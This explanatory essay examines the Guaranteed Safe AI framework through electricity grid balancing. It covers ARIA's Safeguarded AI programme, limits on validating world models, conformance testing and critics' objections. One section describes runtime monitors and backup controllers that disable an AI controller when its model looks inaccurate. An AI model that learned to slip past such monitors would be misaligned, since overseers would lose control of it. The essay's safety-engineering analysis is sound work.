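Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a framework with three components:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A procedure that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the strongest cases this is a proof certificate, which a small, trusted program can check.

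For an AI system that controls a power grid, the specification might be that frequency never falls below 59.5 hertz after the loss of any one generator. The world model would then have to describe the generators, their governors, the lines and the customers' equipment.

The logic is easiest to see with sets. Let M be everything that can happen in the model when the controller is in charge, R everything that can happen in reality, and S everything the specification accepts. The verifier proves that M lies inside S:

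M ⊆ S

It follows that if R lies inside M, meaning that the model covers everything that can really happen, then R also lies inside S. The proof cannot establish that R lies inside M, because that is a claim about the world. If the claim is false, the controller may still be safe, but the proof does not show that it is.

A similar rule applies to probabilities. Suppose the proof bounds the chance of a violation in the model at δ, and the chance that real events go beyond what the model covers is at most η. The chance of a real violation is then at most δ + η. If δ is one in a million and η is one in a hundred, this bound is just over one in a hundred, and a stronger proof would hardly reduce it.

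Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this calculation for a system that acts in steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that issues an instruction every four seconds, or 21,600 a day, and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 97.9 percent for a day and less than 0.1 percent for a year. The true probability could be much higher, since many model errors do no harm, but the guarantee is too weak to rely on.

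This formula suits errors that arise anew at each step. Many errors in grid models lasted for years and did no damage until a large disturbance, so a long run of harmless steps is weak evidence that a model has no such errors.

The word "verification" can also mislead, because in guaranteed-safe AI it means proving something about a system within a model, not checking the model against the actual equipment. The verifier does not check settings at a power plant or compare predictions with recordings, so a certified controller's world model would still need both verification and validation as NERC defines them.

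### How the framework deals with a doubtful model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking how much weight it gives to models that humans have made |
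| 3 | Causal models, perhaps produced with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None: the specification has to hold in every possible world |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places hand-built models at level 4 or 5, because building a model by hand should give the best understanding of its assumptions. The grid record is a reason for caution, since engineers built the western grid's models largely by hand from well-understood physics, and those models still included a response from steam plants that the real plants did not have. The level describes what a method could achieve, so someone still has to check whether a particular model achieves it.

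Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone is not enough to build a world model. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that modellers can't deduce from physical laws and have to infer from data. The same is true of protection settings on the grid.

The guaranteed-safe AI framework requires the world model to represent its own uncertainty and the conditions in which it applies. People should be able to audit the relevant parts or monitor them while the system runs. For models written by AI, Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges. Their position paper proposes research strategies but does not set a test schedule or a pass mark for comparing a world model with measurements.

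### Grid balancing in ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, took up these ideas in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. When it launched the programme, ARIA (2024) named electricity grid balancing (keeping supply equal to demand) as an example.

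David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, was also a lead author on the framework paper. In the original programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he suggested using AI to decide how much each plant should produce from moment to moment, and to keep network models up to date as customers install solar panels. Balancing Britain's grid costs more than £3 billion a year, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*.

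Dalrymple wanted early applications to be scientifically well understood, predictable in principle, and not seriously difficult to measure in enough detail. Grid balancing meets only some of these conditions. The laws governing the network are well known, but planners often do not know a plant's settings or what customers have switched on. The difficulty also depends on the specification. A proof that lines stay within their thermal ratings may need only a power flow model, while a proof that the grid survives the loss of a generator needs a dynamic model.

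The University of Oxford (2025) announced in April that ARIA would fund SAGEflex, a project to coordinate small devices at the edge of the grid. The researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to work together. According to the university's *SAGEflex* page, the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting such methods. The project's aims include test problems of increasing size and software that could work with ARIA's gatekeeper, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*.

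ARIA has since moved away from the grid. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was improving faster than he had expected, so many of the capabilities the programme had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though first-round projects could finish, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its reasons were the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the decision is not evidence that grid models are too inaccurate for the purpose.

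The new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It puts cybersecurity first and keeps grid balancing as a possible later use. By November 2026, the open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The programme therefore seems unlikely to put a certified controller in charge of a real grid before it is due to end in late 2027.

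NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, is bringing AI into its control room without ARIA. It is working with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, to improve the instructions it sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The Smith Institute is responsible for a separate verification and validation project.

### A valid proof and a 0.67 hertz dip

Suppose a controller must keep any dip in frequency smaller than 0.5 hertz, because relays start disconnecting customers at 59.5 hertz. The verifier proves that in the world model, the worst loss of a generator causes a dip of 0.4 hertz, so the controller gets its certificate with a margin of 0.1 hertz.

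Now suppose the model has the same error as the standard western database of 1996, which showed only 60 percent of the true dip. The real dip would be:

0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 hertz

Frequency would fall toward 59.33 hertz, and relays would start disconnecting customers before it got there. Every step of the proof would still be correct, and a proof-checking program would still accept it, because the program checks the reasoning and not the governor data.

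The certificate would still hold with a smaller model error, as long as the model shows at least 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, of the true dip. If engineers knew that the model never understated the dip by more than 10 percent, the real dip could be at most 0.4/0.9, or 0.44 hertz, and the controller would be safe. An imperfect model can therefore support a sound guarantee, but only if someone can bound its error for the worst loss as well as for the milder ones in the recordings.

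### What could carry over from the grid

Dalrymple and colleagues compare the standards they want for AI with those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. The comparison with grid model validation and the judgements about which parts of it would transfer are inferences from the grid record.

The most useful part of the practice may be the rule that each component has a named owner who is responsible for its model. MOD-026-2 also requires the owner to list the parameters it could not verify. If suppliers of parts of a world model had to provide a similar list, the verifier could treat each unverified value as unknown within a range. The proof would then have to hold across the whole range instead of relying on a manufacturer's unchecked default.

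Grid engineers also check a model against documents and, separately, against measurements. A world model needs both checks. If an AI system had written the world model from the plants' manuals, checking it against those manuals would not have revealed the saturation error that recordings exposed at Palo Verde.

A model has to be checked against recordings that are independent of it, and a state estimator's output may not be. Circular checks could be more likely with AI-built models, because the same AI system might clean the data, write the model and report how well the two agree. An independent tester could hold back some raw recordings for the final comparison.

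The duty to update a plant's model after a change could also apply to world models, but the normal deadline of 180 days is too long for a certificate. Once a firmware update has changed the inverters, the proof no longer describes them. It would be safer to suspend the certificate until someone has checked the change, and let a simpler controller run the grid in the meantime.

Public failure reports are easy to overlook because they are not part of any model. NERC and AEMO published detailed accounts of how solar plants and wind farms had disconnected, so engineers elsewhere could check for the same settings. A developer of certified AI might prefer to keep a world model's failure secret, especially if it sells the same model to other customers, who most need to know about the failure.

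The practice works best for engineered systems. Grid equipment has owners with legal duties, and the western grid regularly has disturbances that are large enough to test a model but usually too small to do much harm. Conditions are much less favourable for other applications in the framework paper, such as an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA or one that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. Nobody can regularly release mild pathogens to test whether a model predicts their effects, and the part of a climate model that describes how people will respond has no owner.

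### Where grid practice falls short

Grid operators' tolerances are not error bounds. AEMO's limits for plant models, for example, exempt 5 percent of samples. If an engineer applied the same rule to frequency over a 30-second recording, the model could be wrong by any amount for 1.5 seconds. The lowest part of a frequency dip determines whether relays cut off customers, and it can last only that long. A limit that supports a proof has to hold at every moment the specification covers, including during disturbances that nobody has recorded.

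The checks are also too rare to establish very low error rates. A regional model can go two years between checks, and a plant model can go ten. Testing alone would require about three million independent tests without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model fails less than once in a million cases. Physical knowledge can replace much of that testing, but it can't replace testing of the settings that people choose.

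The most serious problem is that a new controller may change the conditions under which the model has to be accurate. Existing recordings come from a grid that people run cautiously. According to AI Frontiers, part of the cost of balancing the grid arises because operators do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready. An AI controller would save money partly by keeping less in reserve. The grid would then spend more time near its limits, where engineers have few recordings and errors in the model matter most.

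A controller that searches for the cheapest safe option will tend to choose options whose safe limits the model overstates. Suppose there are ten ways to run the grid, each with a true limit of 4,000 megawatts, and the model's errors in those limits are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. If the controller picks the option with the highest modelled limit, that limit will be too high by about 154 megawatts on average. With a thousand options, the average overestimate rises to about 324 megawatts, even though the model is no less accurate.

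Dalrymple and colleagues warn about a similar effect in safety specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it. The grid example suggests that world models need the same caution. Testing the model on randomly chosen operating conditions would miss the effect, so engineers should test it in the conditions that the controller chooses.

Copies of one controller can also make the same mistake together, like generator models that share a bias. If thousands of home batteries run the same learned policy and their model incorrectly predicts how they will respond to a voltage dip, they may all respond wrongly at once.

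### Models that cover a range of behaviour

Dalrymple and colleagues propose handling uncertainty by making the model deliberately broad. For human behaviour, for example, they suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours without choosing among them. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, theory teams in ARIA's programme are looking for mathematics that can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system in this way.

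In the frequency example, the modeller could assume that the simulation shows 60 to 100 percent of the true dip. The real dip would then lie between 0.4 and 0.67 hertz, and the proof would fail because the upper figure exceeds 0.5 hertz. This is the right result because it keeps the controller from going into service on a false assurance. The operator could keep more fast reserves or reduce the largest possible loss. If the dip is proportional to the loss, cutting the loss by a quarter brings the worst case down to 0.5 hertz.

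The range is difficult to choose. A modeller who relied on the 2003 study of western governors might have assumed a range from 40 to 100 percent of the modelled response. In Texas, generators gave less than a quarter of the modelled response, which is below that range, even though the range came from measurements on a large grid.

A range also cannot include behaviour that nobody has thought of. Widening every parameter of the South Australian wind farm models would not have covered the turbines' limit on repeated voltage dips, because the models had no such parameter. One remedy is for the model to let any plant disconnect at any time unless its owner has shown that it will not. This would cover the unknown limit, but if every plant could disconnect at once, no controller could pass. The modeller then has to rely on judgement again to decide how many plants could plausibly fail at the same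 time.

### Checking recordings against the range

Conformance testing is the natural way to validate such a model. Engineers feed a recorded disturbance into the model, calculate every response the model allows, and check whether the recorded response is among them. Suppose a generator trips and the model allows a frequency dip of 0.12 to 0.20 hertz. A recorded dip of 0.17 hertz conforms, but one of 0.22 hertz refutes the model if the difference is too large to be a measurement error. Any proof that relies on the model is then in doubt.

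Checking whether measured values stay inside the model's predicted range suits a certificate better than the usual grid comparison, in which engineers judge whether two curves are close. A proof requires the real value to stay inside the range but doesn't require the model to predict it exactly, so a small excursion outside the range matters more than a large difference within it.

A modeller can make a conformance test easier to pass by widening the range, for example to between 0.05 and 0.60 hertz. But the verifier would then struggle to prove anything useful, which discourages the modeller from widening it too far. An engineer who merely adjusts a grid model until its curve fits has no such deterrent. Because a wider range makes the test easier to pass, a report of a passed test should state how wide the range was.

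Comparing a model with recordings can show that it is wrong, but not that it covers everything, however many recordings are used. Conformance testing would probably have caught the 1996 governor error, because the effect of inactive governors is also visible in small frequency dips. It would not have caught the South Australian limits until several faults happened close together.

### Monitors and backup controllers

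If nobody can show in advance that the world model covers everything, another option is to monitor the system while it runs and disable the AI controller if the model looks inaccurate, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. They point out that switching off the controller may itself be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car, so a trustworthy backup has to bring the system to a safe state. Dalrymple wanted the backup to trade performance for stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one combined system.

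*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier has to ensure only that the system stays in states from which a simpler, more cautious controller could recover. It does not have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. The check needs to look only a short time ahead, at least two steps, so it is much easier than a proof that covers a whole year.

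How well this would work on a grid depends on how quickly a failure develops. On August 10, 1996, 76 seconds passed between the tree contact that started the final sequence and the opening of the California-Oregon Intertie. In that time, a monitor that detected the missing damping could have triggered a backup controller to cut the flow to California. In South Australia, the two large losses of wind power came seven seconds apart, and frequency then fell too fast for even the automatic relays. In the Blue Cut fire, solar inverters could trip within 10 milliseconds, while a PMU taking 30 samples a second records one every 33 milliseconds.

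The frequency example is somewhere in between. At first the real and simulated frequency fall at the same rate, because that rate depends on inertia, which the model has right. They separate once the governors should be responding. If the monitor triggers only when frequency passes the predicted minimum of 59.6 hertz, 0.1 hertz is left before the relays act, which gives the backup one second if frequency is falling at 0.1 hertz per second. A monitor that compares the whole curve with the prediction would detect the difference sooner but would be more likely to raise false alarms.

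A backup that depends on the same model is exposed to the same errors. To decide whether a state is recoverable, the verifier has to predict how the grid will respond once the backup takes over, so a model that overstates the governors' response will also overstate how large a disturbance the backup can handle. The backup should therefore rely on as few assumptions as possible. The relays that disconnect customers at low frequency are a good example, because they act on the measured frequency, whatever is making it fall. But the South Australian blackout shows that they still need enough time to act.

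A monitor is more useful if it compares the governors' response with the model during every small disturbance, because it can then withdraw the certificate before a large generator trips. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or move to a safe mode. On a grid, a new certificate could start from the latest measurements and account for lines that have just failed. That would help with outdated starting conditions, but every renewal could still miss a hidden protection setting.

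### Critics and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers proved that the software that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. He cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. He also doubts that anyone could collect enough data on the initial state of a complicated system, and expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

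Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that someone with a world model, a specification and a verifier hasn't removed the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because they still have to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats concern them.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the co-author's reply, accepts that every guarantee is about a model, and distinguishes exact models from accurate ones. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is not exact, but it is accurate if the temperature does stay below 50. Such a model also does not need complete data on initial conditions. The reply points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and argues that a world model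 at least makes them explicit.

The grid record gives some support to both sides. Operators have long run the grid reliably with approximate models and margins, so Dickson's standard of precise physical simulation is stricter than many useful guarantees would require. But the 0.4 hertz figure in the frequency example was also an upper limit, and it was false. A limit is easier to get right than an exact value, but someone still has to show that it holds. Explicit assumptions help only if people check them. The assumptions about governors in the western database were written in a form that any engineer could read, yet they stayed wrong for years.

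Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become capable enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably, it should be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. The grid's history suggests a weakness in this argument. Reliable action requires good predictions about common situations, but a guarantee also has to cover rare ones. On most days, operators ran the western grid successfully with models that were badly wrong about August 10.

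The two sides come closest to agreeing about software. Dickson accepts that formal proofs can establish important properties of programs, and ARIA now spends its money on such proofs. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure. Its proof would depend on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, but not on how hundreds of generators respond when frequency falls.
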